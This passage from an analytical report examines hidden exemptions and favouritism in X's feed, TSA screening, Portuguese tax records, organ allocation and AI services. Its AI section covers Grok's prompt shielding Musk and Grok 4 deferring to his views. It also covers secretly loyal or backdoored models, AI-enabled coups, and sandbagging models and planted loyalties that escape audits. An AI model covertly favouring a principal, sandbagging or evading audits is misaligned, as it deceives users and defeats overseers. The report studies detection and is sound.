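Graham and Andrejevic acknowledged that nobody could be sure without access to X's systems. They also could not guarantee that they had every post, because X had restricted researchers' access to data. X did not answer a request for comment. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper, found the pattern compelling but said it was hard to tell whether it was deliberate or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

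### Audits with test accounts and random assignment

New accounts avoid one of these problems, because they have no history suggesting an interest in Musk. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) created 12 accounts that did not follow him or actively engage with his posts. All 12 saw his posts in the For You feed within two sessions, and his posts appeared in about 90% of all sessions.

This shows that people who had never chosen to follow Musk could hardly avoid his posts, but that could happen without a boost. A feed with no data about a new user is likely to show whatever is popular with everyone else, and Musk was extremely popular. A better test would have compared him with other accounts whose posts got similar engagement. If those accounts had appeared in only 30% of sessions, engagement alone couldn't explain why he appeared in 90%.

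Any advantage in recommendations could matter a great deal, because it can put an account's posts in front of people who never chose to see them. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) reported that about half of the posts in users' timelines came from accounts they didn't follow.

But automated test accounts are not real users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes the common criticism that an algorithm may simply reflect what people like, so an audit that ignores their behaviour can't show that the algorithm amplifies anything. One solution is to compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. In one of the largest studies of this kind, Twitter's team and outside academics randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning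 ones. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so differences in taste can't explain the result.

More recent studies of X examine what kind of content it favours. Graham describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to different feeds. The For You feed made users' political opinions more conservative. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports on a study of provocative posts. Neither result shows that X makes an exception for a named account. An algorithm that rewards provocation would help Musk if he posts provocatively, as it would any other user.

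### Telling a boost from popularity

An auditor with X's internal records could recompute the scores. X would need to log the model's predictions for each post, the final score and the post's position in the feed. The auditor could apply the published weights to the predictions and compare the results with the recorded scores. If they matched for every account except one, that account would have a multiplier or an exemption. Popularity couldn't cause such a mismatch, because the predictions would already reflect it.

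This test would miss favouritism in the model itself, which the auditor could look for by comparing the model's predictions with what viewers did. Suppose the model gives Musk's posts a 4% chance of a like but only 2% of viewers like them. If its predictions for similar accounts are accurate, it is overrating Musk's posts and giving them more reach than his audience's interest justifies. The auditor would have to repeat the check for replies, reposts and the other actions, since the model could be wrong about any of them.

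Outsiders could try a rougher version using engagement per view. When a feed pushes an account beyond its interested audience, the extra viewers should respond less than viewers of competing posts in the same positions. But the public counts combine followers with strangers, and people who saw a post in the feed with people who followed a link in a news story. X could publish these breakdowns for its largest accounts without revealing what any individual user had seen.

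Timing would also help if researchers had better comparisons. News about Musk should also increase searches for his name and interest in him on other platforms, and the effect should fade as the story does. A boost in X's code would raise his views only on X, affect his posts about rockets as much as those about Trump, and last until somebody changed the setting. Graham and Andrejevic could have tested part of this by separating his political posts from the rest.

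The most direct evidence would be the history of changes to X's code and settings. If engineers gave Musk a multiplier in February 2023, that history should show who added it, what value they chose and when they lowered or removed it. The entries for July 2024 would show whether anyone changed how X treated his account that week. X could disclose this without revealing trade secrets, because it would only have to release changes that referred to particular accounts.

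## Exemptions in government screening and public allocation systems

Public bodies can also exempt people from rules they apply to everyone else, and those who lose out usually can't turn to another provider. A traveller can't choose a different airport security agency, and every American who needs a dead donor's kidney depends on the same national system. How much outsiders can learn about these exemptions depends heavily on whether anyone records each one.

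### Quiet Skies

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, used a program called Quiet Skies to flag travellers for possible extra screening at airports and monitoring on flights. Merit Street Media's *DHS halts 'Quiet Skies' program following Republican claims* reports that several factors could put someone on the list, including travel patterns. The list temporarily included Tulsi Gabbard, who later became Director of National Intelligence. An exemption would have stopped the rules from having their usual effect on a particular traveller.

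In June 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the TSA, said that the agency had granted such an exemption to William Shaheen, the husband of Democratic senator Jeanne Shaheen. WORLD's *TSA axes Quiet Skies watchlist program* reports that, according to DHS, he had a blanket exemption even though he had travelled three times with a known or suspected terrorist. The Washington Examiner reported that DHS also alleged that the senator had personally lobbied David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, to grant it.

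These allegations need separate proof. A senator might contact the agency only to ask why it kept searching her husband. If the TSA had flagged him by mistake, removing the flag would have corrected a false positive. The removal would have been a privilege if it also exempted him from future flags, as the word "blanket" implies, or if a traveller with the same record but no relative in the Senate could not have got it. Travelling with someone on a watchlist does not prove wrongdoing, and the lists contain errors. According to Senator Rand Paul's office, one witness at a later Senate hearing was a whistleblower whose wife had been on a watchlist because of mistaken identity.

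DHS said that it and the TSA had found documentation of inconsistent vetting. The House Oversight Committee (2025) then asked for records that could test this, including complete lists of exempted people, the justifications and who had approved them. Its letter cited DHS's own announcement about the senator's husband, so it isn't independent confirmation of that exemption. The full lists would show whether exemptions followed party, office or something more mundane, such as repeated mistaken matches, which can't be determined from a few names that a department's political leaders choose to publish.

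The parties mostly argued about a different accusation, that the Biden administration had used Quiet Skies against its opponents. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Green Applauds Secretary Noem's Move to Dismantle Quiet Skies Program* (2025), Republican chairman Mark Green called the program "solely" a political watch list. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, replied in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025) that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem was "lying" about this. Neither statement is evidence about exemptions, because the TSA could have targeted political opponents or spared well-connected travellers and done either without the other.

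Noem ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. DHS said the program cost $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack. Any exemptions ended with it, so only old records can now establish who had them.

### Portugal's VIP list

In Portugal, an official inspection confirmed that the tax authority had kept a secret list of "VIP taxpayers". Its head of audit had told more than 300 trainee inspectors about a "VIP package" that let staff see who was opening certain people's tax files. On 16 March 2015, after press reports about the list, the finance ministry asked its inspectorate, the IGF, to investigate. *Maria Luís Albuquerque opens investigation to the list of 'VIP taxpayers'* (2015), a translated news report, says that the ministry chose the IGF because it was outside the tax authority. António Brigas Afonso, the head of the authority, resigned on 18 March.

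The inspectors found that the list included the president, the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and Paulo Núncio, the secretary of state responsible for taxes, according to The Portugal News. The system triggered an alarm if an employee opened one of their files. It began operating before a senior official authorised it on 10 October 2014 and was still running more than ten days after Brigas Afonso ordered its closure on 23 February 2015. An auditor who relied on the written orders would have got both the start and end dates wrong.

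Tax secrecy covers every Portuguese taxpayer, but the alarm enforced it much better for the few people on the list, even though the list didn't lower anyone's tax bill. If a clerk looked up the prime minister's income out of curiosity, the authority could find out immediately. Looking up a neighbour's income set off no alarm, so the neighbour was less likely to learn that someone had violated their privacy.

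Prominent people attract more snooping, so an agency that can investigate only a few alerts has some reason to watch their files first. This argument resembles the one for cross-check and has the same weakness. Footballers and actors attract curiosity too, but the four people the inspectors identified were all politicians. The authority could have protected everyone by recording every access and checking a random sample, or by triggering an alert whenever an employee opened a file without a related case.

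An alarm of this kind can also discourage legitimate work. An inspector with good reason to examine a minister's tax return might not open the file if doing so would alert superiors. The extra privacy that protects the minister from gossip would then also protect the minister from tax inspection.

In May, Núncio sent the inspectors' report to parliament. According to *Paul Nuncio considers that tax authorities should consider introducing* (2015), another translated news report, he told the tax authority to consider disciplinary proceedings against those responsible and to produce by mid-June a plan for protecting taxpayers' data. Núncio had a conflict of interest because he was directing the response to a list that protected him, though this doesn't prove that he had asked for the protection or known about it.

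### How patients lose their place in line for an organ

The American transplant system makes exceptions to a public ranking, and the people who benefit differ from one organ to the next. When a donor organ becomes available, software finds patients with a suitable blood type, size and other traits. It then ranks them under national rules that consider how sick they are, how long they have waited and how far away they live. Transplant staff call this ranking a match run. One of 55 nonprofit organ procurement organisations offers the organ to the first patient's doctor and is supposed to continue down the list until a doctor accepts.

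The organisations can also bypass the waiting list. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that they usually do this through an "open offer", which lets a hospital they choose give the organ to any of its patients. In April 2024, a 15-year-old boy in Michigan was first in line for a kidney in exceptional condition, and his surgeon had offered to collect the kidney himself. The organisation in charge instead made an open offer to an Illinois hospital, which gave the kidney to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

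Open offers give the chosen hospitals more transplants and more revenue, and the hospitals then decide which patients benefit. At least 16 hospitals had drawn up "hot lists" of patients to call. One said its list contained patients who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs, which is a sensible reason to call them first. But hospitals also have an incentive to pick healthier patients, since regulators and insurers judge them on how many patients survive the first year. About 80% of donated hearts went to people sick enough to be in hospital, compared with less than 40% of the hearts that skipped the list.

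Some organisations regularly favoured particular hospitals or doctors. Lifebanc, in northeast Ohio, allocated 362 organs out of order over two years, and 207 of them (57%) went to the Cleveland Clinic, according to Axios' *Northeast Ohio nonprofit gave organs out of order, NYT reports* (2025). Lifebanc had hired senior leaders from the clinic and paid it for medical advisers. Its chief executive said that organisations make out-of-order offers to hospitals they expect to accept. However, a rival hospital nearby accepted organs at a higher rate. She replied that it got such offers too. In South Carolina, former employees described a spreadsheet of preferred doctors' phone numbers for staff who were too busy to work through the list. The organisation's chief executive said staff used it only to save organs at risk of going to waste.

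Procurement organisations say skipping saves organs that would otherwise spoil while one doctor after another declines them. Their trade association, AOPO, calls such placements "rescue pathways" and says conflicting federal policies make them necessary. The government grades procurement organisations on how many organs they place but hospitals on how their patients fare, so the organisations want to place difficult organs and the hospitals are wary of accepting them. The argument for skipping is strong for an old or damaged kidney that 50 hospitals have refused, but much weaker for the 37% of out-of-order kidneys in 2024 that scored above average.

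### Counting the exceptions

When an organisation passes over patients, it normally records a bypass code in the national system. The codes include 861 for the organisation's own operational reasons, 862 for a donor's medical urgency and 863 for an attempt to place the organ quickly. The ranking and the final recipient are also recorded, so researchers can work out which organs were allocated out of order.

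In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted a kidney as out of sequence if one of these codes, or an equivalent written explanation, appeared higher on the list than the patient who received it. For example, if the first such code appeared at position 100, a kidney that went to patient 150 was out of sequence, but one that went to patient 30 was not.

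The table uses their counts for 2020 to 2024. They give a percentage only for 2024, so the other four percentages are estimates, calculated by dividing each year's count by the five-year average of about 18,450 transplanted kidneys a year. The 2019 kidney figures come from DocWire News' *Frequency of Kidneys Allocated Out of Sequence*, and the 2025 kidney figures come from He, Thomas and Reed (2026), *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. For all organs, the 2019 and 2024 figures come from Wilkerson (2025), *AOOS Workgroup Update*, and the June 2025 figure comes from Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

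| Period | Kidneys out of sequence | Share of kidneys | Share of all organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 291 | 2.1% | About 1% |
| 2020 | 328 | About 2% | – |
| 2021 | 789 | About 4% | – |
| 2022 | 2,089 | About 11% | – |
| 2023 | 3,489 | About 19% | – |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 22.6% | About 18% |
| Year to October 2025 | 3,807 | 16.8% | 15.2% in June |

The numbers depend on how "out of sequence" is defined. Another study, which the law firm Hooper Lundy summarised, found only 2,927 out-of-sequence kidneys in 2023, or 16%. Yu and colleagues searched written explanations for phrases such as "open offer", which may account for some of the difference. But both studies found a steep rise, and anyone with access to the registry can investigate why they disagree.

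Outsiders can study logged overrides without a leaked list. They can count them by year, organisation and beneficiary, and compare them with all the decisions that followed the rules. The *Times* analysed more than 500,000 transplants. DocWire News reports that two organisations made 54% of the kidney exceptions between 2015 and 2019, so a regulator could have questioned those two before the practice spread. An unlogged list stays secret until an insider reveals it, as happened with cross-check and the Portuguese alarms, and even then the names don't show how often the exemption changed a decision.

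The records also made it possible to test the organisations' main defence, that they skipped patients only as a last resort. Yu and colleagues examined 4,313 donors who each gave one kidney that was allocated in list order and one that wasn't. This is close to a paired test, because both kidneys came from the same body and a hospital had accepted one of them through the normal process. If the defence were true, the organisations should have gone far down the list with the other kidney before skipping anyone. They typically reached position 393 before the first bypass code in 2020, but only position 28 by 2024.

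Two kidneys from one donor can differ, since one may have a damaged artery or may have spent longer on ice. The kidneys that left the list spent about five hours longer outside the body before transplant. But such differences don't easily explain the early bypasses. When organisations left the list before position 100, the refusals until then were more likely to concern the patient, such as a bad immune match, and less likely to concern the organ, so the kidney may still have suited the next patient on the list.

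The recipients of the two kidneys also differed:

| Recipients | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

Because the ranking rewards long waits, almost any departure from the list would tend to favor patients with less time on dialysis, so the difference in dialysis time doesn't prove that anyone preferred them. The differences in race and insurance might partly follow from the difference in waiting time, or from which hospitals got the offers. A count of overrides can show that the exceptions moved kidneys towards better-off patients, but not that anyone intended it.

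### What the records miss

A bypass code is accurate only if the person entering it gives the real reason for the skip. Several employees told the *Times* that they always gave "time constraints" as the reason, even when this was false. A false code hides the motive for a skip, although the recipient's place on the list still reveals that the skip happened. Official reviewers had the codes and rarely questioned them. The system's oversight committee closed more than 99.5% of its cases on skipped patients without action, usually concluding that the organ had been at risk of going to waste.

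Missing entries are a worse problem. Some employees made open offers by phone and logged them only if the hospital used the organ. If an organisation makes 100 such offers and 40 succeed, its records could show 40 attempts and 40 successes. The *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, has a similar gap. In it, HRSA describes a hypothetical organisation with a success rate of almost 99% for out-of-sequence organs (154 of 156 transplanted), but warns that the data leave out organs that no hospital accepted. Such figures can't show whether skipping the list saves organs.

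The log is also not reliable enough to confirm an organisation's claim that it had only an hour left to place a kidney, even if it is true. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, told the government that its computer system had no reliable timestamps for this purpose, because organisations have 30 days to complete the record of a match run. OPTN (2025) added that staff also use code 799, "Other, specify", for legitimate bypasses, so someone has to read the written explanations to tell which bypasses were legitimate.

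Hospitals can also favour a patient without using a bypass code, by declining a kidney for their highest-ranked patient and accepting it for another further down. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* points out that the OPTN doesn't track whether such choices were medically necessary. These choices appear in the records as ordinary refusals, although the effect on the skipped patient is the same as when a bypass code is used.

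Patients can rarely tell that they have been skipped, even though researchers can count the skips. Hospitals rarely tell patients where they rank, and a skipped patient never gets a call. The *Times* found that more than 1,200 people had died in five years after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped, though doctors might have declined some of those organs anyway. Some families learned about the skips from reporters.

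### Reforms since 2025

In February 2025, the government ordered the OPTN to produce a plan to address the problem. That August, HRSA put the rate of skipping on a public website, according to its *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. It also developed compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). These compare each organisation's use of bypass codes with the national rate and list the hospitals that get the most out-of-sequence organs. The individual reports are not public, because an organisation may handle so few organs of one type in a month that readers could identify a patient.

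Skipping has fallen from nearly 20% of transplants in 2024 to about 9%, according to a later *Times* figure quoted in *Good news for the weekend?* by the blogger aritang. The public website can't be the only cause, because the share had already fallen to 15.2% in June 2025, two months before the site launched. The February order and the *Times* investigation may have made organisations more cautious. Aritang and colleagues also point out that in October 2024 the OPTN changed how it scores kidneys, which could have made some easier to place through the normal process.

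If skipping had been rescuing large numbers of kidneys, hospitals should have transplanted a smaller share of recovered kidneys as skipping became rarer. In the figures from He and colleagues, that share rose from about 70% to 72% while out-of-sequence allocation fell from 20.2% to 16.8%. The change in scoring could have masked some losses, but there is no sign of the widespread waste that the organisations said they were preventing.

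Other reforms would fill gaps in the records. In January 2026, a working group proposed counting an offer as valid only if the organisation sends it electronically through the national system, with a timestamp and a link to a specific patient (OPTN (2026) summarises the board meeting). That would rule out unrecorded phone offers and open offers that name only a hospital. By April, the group had also drawn up criteria for hard-to-place kidneys that could follow a faster route, according to OPTN (2026), but some of the work was on hold pending further review or new technology. GAO, Congress's audit office, has criticised the health department for lacking detailed plans for the next stage of reform.

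A published fast route would turn some of today's exceptions into part of the stated policy. Organisations could still quickly place a kidney that met the criteria, and patients could find out in advance when that might happen. If an organisation skipped patients for a kidney that didn't meet the criteria, the override would be much easier to spot and much harder to justify.

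## AI models that follow different rules for different users

A company that runs a chatbot can treat users differently through the model's training, the instructions the model receives or the software around it. The model's replies depend on all three. It doesn't look up a rule and then decide whether to apply it, so there may be no record of why it helped one customer and refused another. By contrast, an organ procurement organisation that skips a kidney patient normally enters a code to explain why.

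### Five places to treat users differently

Suppose a student and a bank's security engineer ask the same AI service to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The service first identifies the account. Its operator can flag an account, much as Meta attaches cross-check tags, and the rest of the system can act on that flag. The service may also route the request, meaning software chooses which of several models answers. The engineer could get a model with fewer restrictions even though both users see the same product name.

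The service also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users normally can't see. If the prompt describes the engineer as an approved tester, the model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Safety filters, usually separate classifiers, block requests or replies that they score as dangerous. The operator can switch these filters off for some accounts. Finally, the model's weights may cause it to reply differently to different people without any flag or instruction.

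An auditor with the company's code and configuration could find the exception in the first four places, because someone has written it down as a flag, a routing rule, a sentence or a setting. Nobody can yet reliably detect a preference for particular people by inspecting a model's weights.

An outsider sees only the final result, and a chance difference between two users can look like an exception, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a model helps with a given request 70% of the time, whoever asks, two people who each ask once will get different results 42% of the time. Comparing two users therefore requires repeating the request many times for each.

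### Exceptions that companies publish

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to the company's products. However, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it had written contractual exceptions to this policy for selected government agencies.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of an exception. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level of safeguards than Anthropic applied to its most capable models.

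Anthropic also lists its criteria for granting an exception, including an agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse, how much independent oversight it has and its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. Continued contact may help the company learn about misuse, but outsiders can't check this willingness, and the criterion could favour agencies that are simply good customers. Anthropic names no agency on the page and sets no threshold for any criterion. Unless Anthropic or an agency announces a contract, the public can't tell which agencies have exceptions, or whether two similar agencies got the same terms.

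Companies also relax safeguards for customers who prove who they are. A defender testing a bank's network and a thief may ask for help exploiting a flaw in the same words. The chance that a flag is wrong (*p* in the inequality used earlier for cross-check) is much higher for a verified defender. This is a reason to treat the two users differently, regardless of their importance to the company.

OpenAI started a program of this kind in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it was adding tiers, and users who passed the strictest verification could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was more restrictive, giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely.

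A later guide, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, says that approved customers can use GPT-5.5 for defensive work and authorised attack tests, but that other safeguards still apply. Approval doesn't automatically include the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. Customers also aren't allowed to pass their access on to their own customers, whereas Meta's Chinese agencies rented out their protected advertising accounts. For Daybreak, which gives vetted customers its most capable models for security work, OpenAI asks for extra identification and details of the applicant's professional use. It concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

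These tiers resemble the proposed fast route for hard-to-place kidneys in that a user who is refused can find out that a higher tier exists and apply for it. The published descriptions give broad categories of permitted work, so users can't predict exactly which requests each tier allows. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI treats equally qualified applicants alike. If it admitted a large customer without the usual identification, that would be a privileged-user exception within a program whose published rules appear fair.

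### An exemption that nobody intended

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could have stopped even a less capable attacker.

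The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic could investigate only by going back to the raw transcripts.

It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how much the first search missed.

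An auditor who re-ran the filters' logged decisions could have found every one correct and still missed the exemption, because the exempt traffic was never logged. Comparing the number of exchanges the service handled with the number the filters checked would have worked better, since a gap of 133 million would show that some traffic was bypassing the filters. An auditor should therefore reconcile the two totals before re-running any decisions.

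After this discovery, Anthropic thought it more likely that it had other problems of this kind that it didn't know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes plans for controls that would stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

### Employee instructions in Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leak contained more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and that people copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic could contain it. Fortune (2026) explained that the leak included the software around the model that supplies its instructions and guardrails, but not the model's weights.

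Developers who read the code found that it checked whether the user worked at Anthropic. Employees got some instructions that other users did not, which one reader described as stricter and more honest. The program also added instructions meant to keep the model from revealing internal code names, unless the employee was working in a listed internal project. Employees could not turn off the code-name instructions.

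Anthropic confirmed the leak and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The statement explains how the code became public but not why employees had different instructions.

The difference has ordinary reasons. Companies often try changes on their own staff first, and customers are unlikely to know any code names to reveal. But if the extra instructions made the assistant more honest, employees had a better product than paying customers, who didn't know about the difference. Researchers could test whether they did by giving the model the same tasks with and without the extra instructions and comparing the replies.

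The leak revealed this exception because Anthropic had put the instructions in software that runs on users' computers. If the company had added them on its servers instead, the leak would not have revealed them.

### Grok, and the difference between a user and a subject

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. Users found that its system prompt included an instruction to avoid sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it.

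The instruction limited what everyone else could learn about Musk from Grok, but it did not give him better service when he used Grok himself. This made him a protected subject, someone the system answers questions about differently no matter who asks, rather than a privileged user, who gets different treatment when asking.

An auditor can look for a privileged user by having different users ask the same question. Finding a protected subject requires a different test, in which one user asks the same question about different people. For example, the auditor could ask Grok which sources accuse Musk of spreading misinformation, then ask the same about the owner of another large platform. The first test would not have revealed Grok 3's instruction, because it was the same for every user.

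In July 2025, people found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. His opinions could influence everyone's answers, although he was neither the user nor the subject. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins.

That explanation is plausible, since a model trained on text linking Grok to xAI and xAI to Musk could come to treat his opinions as the company's without any instruction. A published system prompt is therefore weak evidence of neutrality, because the model could defer to its owner even if the prompt never mentions him.

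### Secret loyalties

A model could also favour someone without running searches that reveal it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally, so Grok 4's searches don't meet its definition if xAI's explanation is right.

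An AI system can be secretly loyal to a person or organization that isn't a privileged user, or that doesn't use the system at all. For example, a purchasing assistant that steers every customer towards one supplier benefits that supplier even if nobody there has ever used the assistant.

A narrow secret loyalty would appear only in particular circumstances and always produce the same action. If the loyalty were broad, the model would look for opportunities to act on it in every conversation and choose how to use them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats broad loyalties as the greater worry, because a model with one could do a large share of the economy's work. Researchers have built narrow examples, but it is an open question whether current methods could produce a broad one.

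People who study the threat differ over whom to suspect. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems, and describes insiders as having only their own access and expertise. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, especially if AI systems have replaced the employees who might have objected. It explains how a chief executive could have AI systems loyal to them make each new generation loyal too, potentially including military systems that could stage a coup.

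A company can guard against a rogue engineer by limiting access and having colleagues review changes, but these controls are much weaker against the person who runs the company. People who suspect a company's leaders will therefore need evidence from someone those leaders don't control, even if Anthropic is right to rate the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its own models as low. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that companies apply access restrictions to executives as well, and that governments buy their testing tools from a different source than their models.

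A model can also favour particular people when nobody designed it to. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading models recommended whether a fictional company should make investments that cost money at first and paid off later. The results of 5,757 trials suggest that the models favoured the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had instructed them to. If an auditor finds that a model favours a particular person, that therefore does not show that anybody intended it.

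### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers test detection methods with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a concealed behaviour and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four human teams look for a hidden objective in one model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt by AI agents at the same game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a different game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which auditors had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

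Two studies built favouritism into AI models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with certain users.

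| Study | Auditors and their access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three human teams with the weights and training data, and one that could only query the model | The three teams found the objective and the fourth did not |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | AI agents with chat, training data and tools for examining the model's internals | 13% of single attempts succeeded, and 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
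| Taylor and colleagues | One human team, with 160 person-hours to question and examine the models, then 80 more with permission to train them | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent with ten guesses per attempt | 35.5% with ordinary chat, and 58% with the best additional tool |
| Lamerton and Roger | Five scripted black-box techniques | 0% unless the auditors knew the politician, and at most 17% if they did |

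The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the hidden behaviours differed in difficulty and the studies counted success differently. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a regulator given those guesses would still have to work out which one was true.

In Lamerton and Roger's tests, detecting the loyalty depended heavily on knowing which politician to suspect. Their main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions for activating it. Yet when auditors did not know the politician's name, the scripted techniques found nothing in 3,150 responses. Telling auditors the name helped, whereas telling them the activating conditions did not. Even with the name, most combinations of model and technique found nothing.

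An auditor could try many names and conditions in turn, but with 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most plausible candidates. For a commercial model, an auditor might begin with the company's executives, its largest investors and the governments it works for.

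*AuditBench* includes a behaviour that closely resembles a privileged-user exception, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee.

The agent did far better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated staff of different AI companies. The agent then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is a black-box method, but ordinary chat services don't let users do it, so an auditor would have to ask the company for access.

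The evidence on whether deeper access helps is mixed. Tools that examine a model's internals, together with searches of its training data, were key to the AI agents' success in the game that Marks and colleagues designed. But in *AuditBench*, the internal tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where hardly any tool improved on ordinary chat. Nobody knows which group a model with a real secret loyalty would resemble.

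False accusations were as big a problem as missed cases. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues' auditors flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones. The rules let the opposing team give the innocent models odd habits that looked suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. Random guessing would have classified half the models correctly on average, which is better than the auditors did in either phase. The main game had only one team and five models, so the results are weak evidence of how often auditors would fail in general.

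Lamerton and Roger had the same difficulty with their automated auditor. When given both the politician and the conditions, it flagged apparent loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. Without an untrained model for comparison, an auditor could have flagged the wrong model. Swapping in other politicians' names also helped. In one such check, a model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% for four others.

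Removing an unwanted behaviour can be easier than detecting it. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, although it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. Similar training might not work for favouritism, because an auditor would need to know what fair treatment looks like in the situation where the model is unfair.

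Investigators can also look at the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations by how concerning they were. Even when only about 3% of the data had been planted to produce the loyalty, one of the three highest-rated conversations was a planted one. A person could easily read three conversations and start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might use data that looks harmless. Outsiders also can't use this method unless the company shares its training data.

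### Why black-box tests cannot rule out every exception

Better tools may raise these success rates, but there is a theoretical limit to what black-box tests can prove. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a classifier whose dishonest trainer plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs activate. The trainer knows how to produce those inputs.

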